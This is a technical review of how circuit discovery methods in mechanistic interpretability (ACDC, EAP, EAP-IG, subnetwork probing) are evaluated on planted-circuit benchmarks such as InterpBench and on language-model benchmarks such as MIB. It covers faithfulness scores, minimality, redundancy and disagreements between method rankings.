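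A single score per edge can't show how inputs combine. Integrated gradients give 0.5 to each input of the OR gate and the AND gate, and would give the same score to each input of the average (a + b) / 2. Removing one input leaves the OR gate's output unchanged, eliminates the AND gate's output and halves the average. No cut-off can separate these cases, because the scores are identical.

Measuring the interaction between every pair of edges requires many measurements. The toy model's 20 edges form 190 pairs, and GPT-2 Small has about 512 million pairs. Pairwise measurements can also miss components that back each other up. If three heads feed an OR gate, removing any two still leaves the output at 1, so all the pairwise interactions are zero.

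Edges in a chain can also have a large interaction, even though neither backs up the other. In the toy model for the IOI task, Input → H1 and H1 → H3 form a chain. Ablating either edge lowers the lead of "Mary" by 6 points, and so does ablating both. The interaction is +6, as if the edges formed an AND gate, whereas a backup would give a negative value.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) found a matching relationship for nodes. The effect of noising a component equals the effect of denoising it plus an interaction with everything that bypasses it. For the OR gate this is 0 = 1 − 1, and for the AND gate it is 1 = 0 + 1. In language models, the interaction can greatly change the results. When the original and corrupted prompts differed only in singular versus plural, noising and denoising ranked GPT-2 Small's heads almost identically, with a rank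 correlation of 0.996. On the IOI task in GPT-2 Medium, where the prompts were less similar, the correlation was 0.15.

### Wrong or merely minimal?

When ACDC returns one head of the OR gate, it finds two of the three planted edges, from that head to the MLP and from the MLP to the output. The resulting circuit has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67, and its output matches the model's exactly. Whether the missing edge is an error depends on what the circuit is for.

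If the goal is the smallest faithful circuit, ACDC's answer is right and the planted circuit is too large. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four degrees of minimality:

- Quasi-minimal: removing at least one particular component breaks the circuit.
- Locally minimal: removing any single component breaks it.
- Subset-minimal: removing any set of components breaks it.
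- Cardinally minimal: no faithful circuit has fewer components.

By these definitions, the circuit with one head is minimal in all four senses. The planted circuit with both heads is only quasi-minimal, because it works with either head alone. A method that searches for small, faithful circuits should therefore lose recall whenever the planted circuit contains true substitutes. The task also has two equally good minimal circuits, one for each head. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves more generally that if two sets of edges with little overlap contribute almost the same to the output, a task can have two very different faithful circuits. The theorem assumes such redundancy and does not show how common it is.

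The circuit with one head is wrong if the goal is to explain how the model computes its answer or to switch off a behaviour. It leaves out a head that is active and sufficient, so removing the head that ACDC found would not change the behaviour. The case for including a silent backup is weaker, because it does nothing while the model runs normally. It belongs in an explanation of how the model responds to damage, but not necessarily in the circuit for the task.

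Hadad and colleagues' work suggests a way to report both answers. They look for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal breaks the model. In the OR example, one blocking set is the edge from the MLP to the output, and another is the pair of edges from the two heads. Choosing one edge from each set gives a minimal circuit, while the list of sets still shows that the heads can replace each other. However, the search takes a lot of computation, and they stopped at sets of three components, in small vision models.

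Current tests with planted circuits probably contain few components that back each other up. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured interactions in the 129 compiled Tracr programs in InterpBench's software repository, and in 99 of them found practically none for any component or input. They did not measure the trained versions, which could have acquired redundancy that the programs lack, although the revised SIIT training discourages it outside the planted circuit. OR gates therefore probably don't explain most of the errors on InterpBench, and a high score there is little evidence of how a method handles backups. Mueller suggests building toy models with redundancy planted on purpose, both as components that are active together and as backups that become active only when another component fails.

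## Can a circuit reproduce the behaviour and still be the wrong one?

When ACDC keeps only one head of an OR gate, the circuit's output matches the model's exactly, although a planted edge is missing. A circuit can therefore score perfectly on faithfulness but not on recovery. The two measures also rank the methods differently. In the 2026 rerun on 16 models with planted circuits, node SP preserved the models' behaviour better than EAP did but found fewer of the planted edges.

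### Two scores for preserved behaviour

Tan and colleagues measured behaviour with two scores from the MIB benchmark. Both are computed from a curve f(s), which gives the faithfulness of the circuit a method returns when it may keep a share s of all edges. As before, the full model has a faithfulness of 1 and the empty circuit has 0.

- Circuit performance ratio (CPR) = the area under the curve. Higher is better.
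- Circuit-model distance (CMD) = the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Lower is better.

The ranks for average precision in the table come from the edge comparison in the same rerun.

| Method | CMD | CPR | Rank by CMD | Rank by average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.043 | 0.956 | 1 | 2 |
| Edge SP | 0.047 | 0.952 | 2 | 3 |
| EAP-IG | 0.054 | 0.945 | 3 | 1 |
| Node SP | 0.138 | 0.861 | 4 | 5 |
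| EAP | 0.168 | 0.831 | 5 | 4 |

CMD and CPR add up to 0.999 for every method, which is the width of the range from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. The circuits therefore practically never outperformed the full models, and the two scores contain the same information here. They would give different information about a circuit that outperformed the full model, because CPR rewards the excess and CMD penalises it.

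ACDC and edge SP both run the partly ablated model during the search, so a loss of behaviour directly affects which edges they keep. EAP-IG never runs the circuit it proposes but still comes close to them. The graph neural network that Tan and colleagues trained to recognise planted edges had a CMD of 0.179, worse than all five methods, although its average precision was about the same as EAP's. They suggest training it to recognise planted edges and to find circuits that reproduce the behaviour at the same time.

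The scores depend mostly on large circuits. Tan and colleagues calculated the areas from ten circuit sizes, joining the points with straight lines. Most of these sizes are small, but they cover only a small part of the horizontal axis. Circuits with 20%, 50% or 100% of the edges account for 85% of each score, while circuits with at most 5%, close to the size of the median planted circuit, account for only 7%.

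### How a method can win on behaviour and lose on edges

Suppose a model has 100 edges and the planted circuit is a chain of four, all of which the model needs. A circuit has a faithfulness of 1 if it contains the whole chain and 0 if any link is missing. Two methods, P and Q, rank the edges as follows:

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the planted edges | 1, 2, 3, 60 | 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| Average precision | 0.77 | 0.28 |
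| Recall at planted size | 0.75 | 0 |
| Smallest of the ten sizes that works | 100% of edges | 10% of edges |
| CMD | 0.75 | 0.07 |

P finds three of the four links immediately, but its circuits don't reproduce the behaviour until they include more than half of the model. Q ranks six wrong edges first. These edges make its precision very low but don't harm the behaviour, because an unnecessary edge carries its original value.

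Methods that train masks to preserve behaviour tend to make errors like Q's. A missing link makes the task loss high, so training tends to open the mask again. A superfluous edge adds only a small penalty, and node SP can't remove a single edge from a node it keeps. EAP can make errors like P's, because it scores each edge separately and a flat gradient can push one essential edge far down the ranking. Three models like P's among the 16 would add 0.14 to a method's mean CMD, which is most of EAP's 0.168. This would fit the earlier sign that EAP does very badly on a few models, but only the scores for individual models could confirm it.

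At the 20% and 50% levels, both methods have a median recall of 1 and node SP has slightly higher median precision, so node SP's better CMD probably doesn't come from larger circuits.

A circuit can even give the right answers with hardly any planted edges. We again use the toy model in which H1 also writes directly to the output and supplies 1 of the 4 points by which "Mary" leads. If the corrupted sentence contains three unrelated names, ablated edges add nothing to the lead. The circuit Input → H1 → Output then gives "Mary" a lead of 1 instead of 4, which is still enough to answer every prompt correctly. But it contains only one of the four planted edges and leaves out the head that supplies three quarters of the lead. Its faithfulness is 0.25 if we measure the lead, and perfect if we only count correct answers.

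### Finding a circuit in a scrambled network

The model does at least use the direct route from H1. A search can also assemble behaviour that the model doesn't have, as SP may have done in the networks with shuffled weights, which Conmy and colleagues call reset networks. The original network is a small transformer with two layers, each with eight attention heads, and no MLPs. It can continue a repeated sequence, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".

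Conmy and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer, which destroys the mechanism but keeps general properties of the activations, such as their average size. They then used each method to search the shuffled network for a circuit whose predictions match the original network's.

All three methods reached a much lower KL divergence on the trained network than on the reset one, so they respond to a real mechanism. But SP and HISP could also reduce the divergence on the reset network with zero ablation, and SP could do so to some extent with corrupted inputs. Conmy and colleagues see this as evidence that these two methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

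Training the masks can explain SP's result but not HISP's, because HISP trains nothing. The scrambled heads may add noise, in which case switching off the worst of them would bring the predictions closer to the original network's without restoring the ability to continue a sequence. A lower divergence is therefore not enough to show that a circuit has this ability. One could test for it by checking whether the circuits complete repeated sequences better than the whole reset network does.

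The test covers one small model without a planted circuit. The same logic applies to models with planted circuits, because scrambling their weights would also give a case where we know there is no circuit to find.

### Does faithfulness favour the better of two circuits?

Faithfulness might still be good enough for choosing between candidate circuits, even if it can't prove that one is right. In October 2026, Geng and colleagues tested this on pairs of circuits of equal size. They measured each circuit's faithfulness as its KL divergence from the full model on 100 validation prompts. On 100 other prompts, they counted how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model, including when the model was wrong. For the task that requires a later year as the answer, they counted valid years instead. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score does worse on the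 second set of prompts.

The study uses 14 tasks, each with a reference circuit. Four references are circuits traced by hand in language models: 963 edges for IOI, 235 edges for the year task, 24 edges for completing Python documentation, and eight attention heads for forming acronyms. The other ten are from InterpBench, but they include every outgoing edge of each planted node, not just the edges InterpBench lists. Geng and colleagues made this change because InterpBench checks whole nodes, and keeping only the listed edges can drop signals that those nodes send elsewhere. The change expanded one circuit from 30 edges to 587.

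To test the score without any discovery method, they made candidates by editing the references. They removed some of the edges, from a single one up to 75%, and added the same number from outside. They then compared the candidates for each task with one another:

| Ablation used to score faithfulness | Pairs misranked | Average loss in those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | 3.7% | 2.9 points |
| Mean | 8.3% | 7.4 points |
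| Zero | 33.0% | 28.8 points |

The loss is the difference, in percentage points, between the two circuits' rates of matching answers. On the year task, zero ablation misranked 53.4% of the pairs, which is worse than chance.

Geng and colleagues also compared each reference circuit with its edited copies. In 1,769 such comparisons on InterpBench, the circuit with fewer matching answers had the better faithfulness score 50 times under resample ablation, and the gap in matching answers was always below five points. Under zero ablation this happened 539 times, and the gap was at least five points in 364 of those cases.

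They then ran four discovery methods 30 times per task and cut every circuit to the size of the reference. This table gives the share of misranked pairs among circuits from the same method, with the average loss in points in brackets:

| Method | Language models, resample | Language models, zero | InterpBench, resample | InterpBench, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 44.1% (4.1) | 7.2% (0.3) | 29.5% (6.0) |
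| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 37.6% (1.4) | 2.5% (0.1) | 5.7% (0.3) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 39.9% (1.4) | 8.4% (0.3) | 51.9% (1.5) |
| Edge SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 42.9% (11.8) | 16.2% (0.1) | 38.9% (0.3) |

Measuring faithfulness in other ways reduced misranking only slightly. With resample ablation on the language models, the KL divergence misranked 18.0% of all discovered pairs, the probability difference 17.6%, and the logit difference 16.4%.

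### How serious are the misrankings?

With resample ablation, most misrankings are minor. Each language model task has 100 test prompts, and each circuit ran three times per prompt with different replacement values, so there are typically 300 answers to compare. The median loss among discovered circuits was 0.67 points, or two answers out of 300. Many of these "worse" circuits might well score higher on new prompts. On InterpBench, only two of 1,310 misrankings lost five points or more. Among the edited circuits, where quality varied more, misrankings that large made up less than 1% of all pairs on both sets of tasks.

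The results differ under zero ablation, where more than a fifth of all edited pairs lost at least five points. But the matching answers always come from runs with resample ablation, so these figures compare two ablations as well as two measures. The results on Tracr models already showed that a circuit can be right for one ablation and wrong for another.

Geng and colleagues acknowledge that matching answers don't prove a circuit has the right mechanism. A wrong circuit can even score higher than the right one by their standard. For example, a circuit as large as the toy model's planted one could use only the direct route from H1, plus two idle edges. If the planted circuit gives "Mary" a lead of 3 on 99% of prompts and a lead of −0.5 on the rest, while the direct route always gives a lead of 1, the direct route matches more answers (100% against 99%). The planted circuit has the lower KL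 divergence (0.02 against 0.24), so ranking by faithfulness correctly puts it first. Geng and colleagues' definition would count this as a misranking.

They attribute the misrankings to ablation changing the conditions in which the circuit works. The remaining components receive some inputs that don't fit the current prompt, and this may affect one circuit more than another for reasons unrelated to the task. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs with a loss of at least 0.5 points and restored the original values on some of the ablated edges. In 96 pairs, they found a set of edges whose restoration corrected the ranking on both the validation and the test prompts. They had sorted the edges into groups, and in 60 pairs restoring about 5% of the groups, typically 17 edges, was enough.

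This is good evidence that the surrounding signals affect the ranking. But the search had up to 50 attempts per pair, so part of its success may only show that the ranking of two similar circuits changes easily. Restored edges can also supply information that the circuit would not compute by itself, which is why Geng and colleagues do not propose the procedure as a new score.

### The case against counting edges

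Even if faithfulness can mislead, Hanna and colleagues argue that edge overlap with a reference circuit can't replace it. In their view, faithfulness is what justifies studying a circuit in place of the model.

They found a small circuit for each of nine tasks in GPT-2 Small, all at least 85% faithful. Then they ran every circuit on the other tasks and compared its faithfulness there with the circuits' overlap, meaning the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Overlap and faithfulness across tasks were strongly correlated, at 0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for edges. But much of the correlation comes from the extremes, since circuits with almost nothing in common rarely work on each other's tasks.

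Moderate node overlap between two circuits is a poor predictor of whether each works on the other's task. The circuit for naming the country of a capital city and the circuit for naming the category of a thing, such as "gems" for diamonds, have a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reaches a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reaches only 0.2 on the category task. The circuits for two variants of the year task have a similar overlap, 0.64, and each works well on the other variant.

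Part of this objection concerns the particular formula. The category circuit is much larger, so it can contain most of the capitals circuit even though the capitals circuit doesn't contain most of it. Reporting precision and recall separately would show this difference, which a single symmetric number hides.

The more serious problem is that overlap treats all edges as equally important. In GPT-2 Small, the edge from the input to the first MLP is often crucial. On subject-verb agreement, EAP scored this edge too low, and EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. Overlap counts that omission the same as any other missing edge. Recovery on planted circuits has the same weakness, as P's ranking shows. Hanna and colleagues suggest weighting each edge by its importance, and on a planted model the weights could come from ablating the planted edges one at a time.

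They also distrust hand-traced reference circuits. They write that many circuits can be equally faithful, but a faithful circuit that is also complete, with no important component missing, should be nearly unique. If a reference were reliable, overlap with it could measure completeness. A planted circuit comes much closer to being such a reference than a hand-traced one does.

### Is there only one right circuit?

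Comparing edges with a reference assumes that one set of edges is correct. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026) casts doubt on this for language models. In its task, the model must copy a token from an earlier occurrence of a sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" it should predict "D". The researchers drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

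The circuits for different bands contained different edges, and those for rarer tokens were larger. But edges that appeared only in the circuit for one band also helped on the others, so these differences don't establish that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms. In the four larger models, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated runs on the same band gave different edges that performed the same function.

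A control experiment shows that these tests can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. In six of the models, ablations confirmed that the two behaviours used different components. The circuits ACDC found in those models differed in both function and structure.

The study also found that keeping all the outgoing edges of the selected components raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Geng and colleagues' InterpBench references keep all outgoing edges too, so the good behaviour of those references is not evidence that the original edge lists would work as well.

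Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, went further and searched for every possible explanation of some very small networks. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested the network's circuits one by one and found many that reproduced its answers without error. A single circuit also allowed several interpretations of what its neurons compute.

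Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", and these are different explanations because their intermediate steps differ. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found that the network implemented both perfectly, each in several places. They measured this by interchange intervention accuracy, which Gupta and colleagues also used to check the InterpBench models.

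A perfect score on this measure therefore shows that the planted algorithm can describe a model, but another algorithm might fit equally well. SIIT narrows the choice by also requiring that nodes outside the circuit have no effect. This excludes explanations that depend on those nodes, but not ones that use the planted nodes differently. The XOR result is an extreme case because the function has only four possible inputs, and many circuits can agree on all four. A task with thousands of inputs should rule out more circuits.

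Méloux and colleagues accept that several such explanations may serve equally well if the aim is to predict or change what a model does. For someone who wants to understand the model, they discuss applying stricter criteria and requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test.

### What a planted circuit can settle

Comparing a discovered circuit with the planted one can show that it reproduces the behaviour through the wrong nodes or edges. In a Tracr model, the weights show which edges can carry a signal, so we can be confident in this judgment once we have chosen the ablation. In an InterpBench model, we can be confident that a node is wrong if resampling it has no effect, but less confident about edges between planted nodes, because those edges were not checked during training.

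Behaviour alone would often not be enough to identify the planted circuit. On all ten InterpBench models in Geng and colleagues' study, EAP-IG's circuits matched the full model's answers at least as often on average as the reference circuit of the same size. On one model, the rates were 100% for EAP-IG and 97.8% for the reference. This doesn't prove that the reference is wrong. The references include every outgoing edge of the planted nodes, so many of their edges are idle. EAP-IG could instead include edges that carry small corrections.

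One can check an individual disagreement by ablating the disputed edge in the full model. If the output changes, the model uses that edge. When the edge is an extra one that the method returned, this means the answer key is incomplete. When it is a planted edge that the method left out, the method has missed part of what the model does, however faithful its circuit is. If the output does not change, the edge may be idle or may have a backup, and one has to ablate several edges together to find out which.

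## Do results on planted circuits hold for ordinary language models?

A planted circuit can settle a disagreement between methods, but only for the model that contains it. Most researchers want to use the methods on language models whose circuits formed in training. Some results hold for both kinds of model. EAP-IG usually beats EAP, and methods that select edges usually beat methods that select nodes. Other results don't hold for both, including the ranking of ACDC and EAP.

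### How natural are the test models?

Gupta and colleagues compared three kinds of test model with a "natural" one, a transformer that learned the same task by ordinary training. The three were a compiled Tracr model, a model trained with SIIT, and one trained with plain IIT, which doesn't penalise influence from outside the circuit. They used two measures:

- Weights: they made a histogram of each model's weights and calculated how far it diverged from the natural model's histogram. They did this for one task, the fraction of "x" tokens.
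- Response to pruning: they ran ACDC on each model at many thresholds, mean-ablated the nodes it rejected, and recorded the accuracy. Then they correlated the accuracies of each pair of models and averaged the result over five tasks.

| Test model | KL divergence from natural weights | Correlation with natural accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |

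The Tracr model is unusual because most of its weights are zero. Models trained with SIIT don't have this peculiarity, but a histogram shows only how often each weight value occurs. Shuffling the entries of a trained weight matrix would destroy its function without changing the histogram, so a low divergence between two models' histograms doesn't show that they compute in similar ways.

The correlations are also weak evidence. Accuracy tends to fall in any model as ACDC removes more of it, so we should expect some correlation between any two models. A correlation also ignores how far the accuracy falls. A model that drops from 100% to 90% to 80% correlates perfectly with one that drops from 100% to 60% to 20%. However, the SIIT and natural models were also the most alike in average accuracy, across all 16 main tasks.

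Plain IIT models look slightly more natural than SIIT models on both measures. Gupta and colleagues consider the differences too small to support a conclusion, but suggest that IIT's higher correlation comes from the nodes it leaves unconstrained. Those nodes often interfere with the planted circuit, so if the suggestion is right, constraining them makes the circuit a more reliable ground truth but the model slightly less natural.

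The "natural" models are tiny transformers trained on a single algorithmic task, not language models, so the comparison can't show whether a planted circuit resembles one in GPT-2. The available evidence suggests a large difference. Resampling a typical node of the planted circuit in InterpBench's IOI model makes the answer wrong 99% of the time, compared with 1.4% for a typical node of the hand-traced circuit in GPT-2 Small. Part of the gap may arise because each step in the planted model has a whole layer to itself. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the circuit in GPT-2 Small is more spread out or has more redundancy.

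### Scores on hand-traced circuits

Before InterpBench, researchers compared methods mainly on circuits traced by hand. The table gives edge AUROCs from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, all with corrupted inputs. The task metric is logit difference for IOI and Python documentation, and probability difference for the task that requires a later year.

| Task | Measure used in the search | ACDC | SP | HISP |
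|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Later year | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Python documentation | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| IOI | task measure | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Later year | task measure | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| Python documentation | task measure | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |

With the KL divergence, ACDC leads on all three tasks, which agrees with its lead over node SP on InterpBench. With the task measures, it comes last on two of the three. (HISP's scores in the first three rows are puzzling, because the KL divergence should have a gradient of zero where HISP takes it.)

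Syed and colleagues then compared EAP with ACDC on the same three tasks. EAP had the highest AUROC on two of them, and ACDC with the KL divergence had the highest on the third. They concluded that EAP outperformed all earlier methods, partly because it was much faster. A year later, InterpBench ranked ACDC first and EAP last.

There are good reasons to doubt the hand-traced answer keys behind the earlier result, which gives some reason to favor the results on planted circuits. In GPT-2 Small, a quarter of the nodes in the IOI circuit each have an effect of 0.8% or less when resampled, no more than the median node outside the circuit. Much of that 0.8% may be the model's ordinary error rate, since the measure counts every wrong answer. Ablating one node at a time therefore gives little reason to include those nodes, although some could be backups.

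The key for the Python task is even more doubtful. The full model scores the right argument name 0.48 points above the wrong ones, on average. With only the key's 37 edges intact, the right name scores 1.6 points below them. ACDC found a 98-edge circuit that scores the right name 0.32 points above the wrong ones. So ACDC's AUROC of 0.982, the best in the table, measures agreement with a circuit that can't do the task by itself.

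Conmy and colleagues also had to make choices when they turned published findings into lists of edges. For the later-year task, including every connection to the queries of certain heads would have more than doubled the size of the circuit, so they included only the connections from early MLPs. A different choice would have changed every method's score. Geng and colleagues also cite other researchers who found inputs on which published circuits behave differently from the full model.

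Sometimes the hand-traced circuit may be right and the method wrong. The IOI circuit includes "negative" heads, which lower the score of the correct name. ACDC never found them when it used the logit difference. With the KL divergence, it found them only at very low thresholds, along with many heads that aren't in the hand-traced circuit. Leaving these heads out is a mistake if a circuit should explain everything the model does on the task, but not if it only has to include whatever produces the right answer. An AUROC can't distinguish this difference in definition from an error in the search.

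### A benchmark with both kinds of model

*MIB* (Mueller and colleagues, 2025) allows a more direct comparison. It covers four language models: GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and easy and hard sets of school science questions. Not every model can do every task, which leaves 11 combinations of model and task.

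The true circuits in these models are unknown, so the benchmark scores circuits by their behaviour. CMD measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the full model's, and CPR rewards high performance. Mueller and colleagues also trained their own version of InterpBench's IOI model. Its true circuit is known, so they report edge AUROC for it.

They included it because completeness, whether a circuit contains every component that matters, is hard to measure without knowing the true circuit. Removing the circuit and checking that the behaviour disappears doesn't establish completeness, because removing only part of the true circuit can also make the behaviour disappear. The methods are also weak on completeness. On the 16 main InterpBench models, Yin and colleagues found that missed edges made up 75% of EAP-IG's errors and 72% of EAP's.

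*MIB* doesn't include ACDC or subnetwork probing. The closest methods it includes are exact edge ablation, which resamples each edge separately in the full model, and uniform gradient sampling (UGS), which trains a mask for every edge. Information flow routes (IFR) scores an edge without ablation, by how closely the source's output resembles the target's input. *MIB* also includes three versions of EAP, which use resampled values, averages, or "optimal" values trained to do as little damage as possible. Its two versions of EAP-IG blend either the inputs or the activations.

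In the table, higher AUROC and lower CMD are better. The last column shows the average over all 11 combinations when results exist for all of them.

| Method | AUROC, planted IOI | CMD, IOI in GPT-2 | CMD, IOI in Qwen | CMD, multiple choice in Qwen | CMD, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| EAP, mean | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
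| EAP, optimal | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | – |
| UGS | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – |
| EAP, resample | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| IFR | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| EAP-IG on nodes | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| EAP on nodes | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Exact edge ablation | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |

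Mueller and colleagues conclude that the input version of EAP-IG is best overall on language models. On the planted circuit, five other methods score higher than it does, and IFR scores the same as it does. IFR is not much better than random on most of the language models.

The rankings differ most for exact edge ablation, which comes first on IOI in GPT-2 Small and last on the planted IOI circuit. If we rank the ten methods other than random by AUROC on the planted model and by CMD in GPT-2 Small, the correlation between the two rankings is about zero, or 0.35 without exact edge ablation. A method's AUROC on the planted model would therefore have been little help in predicting its CMD on the same task in GPT-2 Small.

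This doesn't prove that the models work differently, because the two columns also use different measures, and a circuit with the wrong edges can still reproduce the behaviour. Mueller and colleagues calculated every CMD with resample ablation, which favours methods that also search with it, whereas the AUROC involves no ablation after the search. This difference may be why using averages hurts EAP on language models but not on the planted circuit.

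A single planted model is also a small sample. Random rankings should have an AUROC of 0.5, but three random seeds averaged 0.44, so the differences among the top methods may mean little. The 0.28 for exact edge ablation is harder to dismiss as noise. Mueller and colleagues point out that they used fewer examples for this slow method, but noise alone should move a score towards 0.5, not far below it. They don't specify whether they ranked edges by signed scores. If they did, planted edges with strongly negative effects would have ended up at the bottom, which could explain the low score.

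### Components that work against the task

The two settings differ more clearly in components with negative effects. CPR is the average faithfulness over circuit sizes, so it can exceed 1 only if some circuits outperform the full model. In Gemma-2, the input version of EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20 on IOI, so on average its circuits favour the right name about three times as strongly as the full model does, relative to the empty circuit. They can do this by leaving out components that favour the wrong name. In Tan and colleagues' tests on planted circuits, the discovered circuits almost never outperformed the full model.

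The two results aren't fully comparable, because Mueller and colleagues built separate circuits for CPR from the edges with the highest signed scores, which deliberately excludes harmful edges. Still, there is no reason for a Tracr-compiled program to contain a component that works against the right answer, so tests on such programs can't show whether a method would find one.

Researchers also disagree about how to score negative components in language models. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD penalises methods for finding them. Such methods include strong negative components even in a small circuit, which lowers its performance and raises its CMD. The objection is fair for small circuits, but the full model contains the same components, so a circuit with the right balance of helpful and harmful ones should still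 match it.

### Do combinations of methods work better?

Later in 2025, researchers competed on the same benchmark in a shared task, an open contest with common data and rules. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes circuit discovery entries from three teams.

Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods in three ways. The first averages the scores from EAP and both kinds of EAP-IG. The second uses EAP-IG's scores as starting values for Edge Pruning, so that the slow method begins near a good solution. The third, a hybrid, averages all four sets of scores. On IOI in Qwen, the hybrid reached a CPR of 1.88, compared with 1.63 for EAP-IG.

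Nikankin and colleagues kept EAP-IG but changed how they selected edges. They recalculated each edge's score on many resampled sets of prompts and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign. They then reserved part of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and filled the rest with the remaining edges whose scores were largest in absolute value. This gave some of the lowest CMDs, such as 0.01 on IOI in Qwen. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama, the CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP.

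The third team, Brunello and colleagues, scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. Their CMD on IOI was excellent in GPT-2 Small (0.02) but poor in Qwen (0.57).

Arad and colleagues see no clear winner, because the best method depends on the measure. Some of the gains over older methods may also be smaller than they appear. The tables are supposed to cover the private test set, but the older methods' figures match Mueller and colleagues' main results, not their separate results for that set. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the hybrid's CPR of 2.43 is well above the 2.30 listed for exact edge ablation, but closer to the 2.39 published for that method on the private set.

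None of the new entries has a score on the planted circuit, so we can't tell whether combining methods helps find the right edges or only helps reproduce the behaviour. Averaging should help if the methods make different errors, but EAP and EAP-IG share some errors because both score each edge separately.

### Which orderings agree?

| Comparison | Planted circuits | Language models |
|---|---|---|
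| EAP-IG and EAP | EAP-IG ahead on InterpBench, mixed on *MIB*'s model | EAP-IG (inputs) ahead on average |
| Edges and nodes | edges usually ahead | edges ahead on CMD |
| ACDC and node SP | ACDC ahead on InterpBench | depends on the measure used in the search |
| ACDC and EAP | ACDC ahead on InterpBench | EAP ahead on two of three hand-traced circuits |
| ACDC and EAP-IG | close on InterpBench | ACDC far ahead on one copying task |
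| EAP with averages and with resampled values | averages slightly ahead on *MIB*'s model | resampled values clearly ahead |

The best-supported result is that EAP-IG outperforms EAP. It does so in both comparisons on InterpBench and, on average, in the language models of *MIB*. The result also holds when researchers score planted models and language models with the same measure, since EAP-IG had the lower CMD in Tan and colleagues' planted models too. The advantage is large for CPR, where the input version of EAP-IG averages 1.56 over the 11 combinations and EAP averages 0.93. For CMD the advantage is small, and the activation version of EAP-IG does slightly worse than EAP.

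Selecting edges should beat selecting nodes in any transformer, because each node that a method keeps brings in many edges.

The results for ACDC and EAP-IG are harder to reconcile. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares them on the task of copying a token from an earlier sequence. In the four larger Pythia models, ACDC's circuits kept 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's circuits with the same number of edges kept 2% to 15%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to be comparably faithful. Using the sizes of ACDC's circuits for the test favours ACDC somewhat, but the gap is far larger than on InterpBench, where the two methods nearly tied.

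Circuit size may be part of the explanation. Many planted circuits have only one edge, but in a circuit with hundreds of edges, one missing edge can ruin the behaviour. ACDC's tests would usually detect that loss, but EAP-IG has no such check.

However, ACDC is often too slow for large models. Seth and colleagues recommend EAP-IG as the default in their software library, *CircuitKIT*, because it is fast and returns similar circuits when the data change slightly. That stability is useful, but a stable method can still return the same wrong edges every time.

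### Can planted circuits validate a method?

Gupta and colleagues concede that results on their small models may not hold for larger ones, but they defend InterpBench as a worst-case check. They argue that a method that can't find accurate circuits in such simple models won't give faithful results in state-of-the-art language models.

A method that fails on a planted circuit may still work on an ordinary language model. Planted circuits are smaller and cleaner, but some of their difficulties are artificial. ACDC with corrupted inputs failed on a compiled program because corrupting the inputs did not change the positions, yet it did well on IOI in GPT-2 Small. Exact edge ablation shows the same pattern in *MIB*. EAP's low scores on InterpBench may be partly due to training the models to perfect accuracy, which is unusual for a language model. A failure on a planted circuit is a good reason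 to look for the cause, but not enough to reject the method.

Supporters of such tests point out that interpretability has few other checks. Researchers can quickly spot a bad idea in image classification from the error rate, but they have no similar score for whether an explanation of a network is true. When researchers applied the standard tools of neuroscience to a 6502 microprocessor, a chip that engineers understand completely, the results looked plausible but missed how the chip works. Nobody could have recognised this failure without already understanding the chip. On this view, to validate a method, researchers need to build a realistic enough model with a known mechanism, and InterpBench is a first attempt that others can improve.

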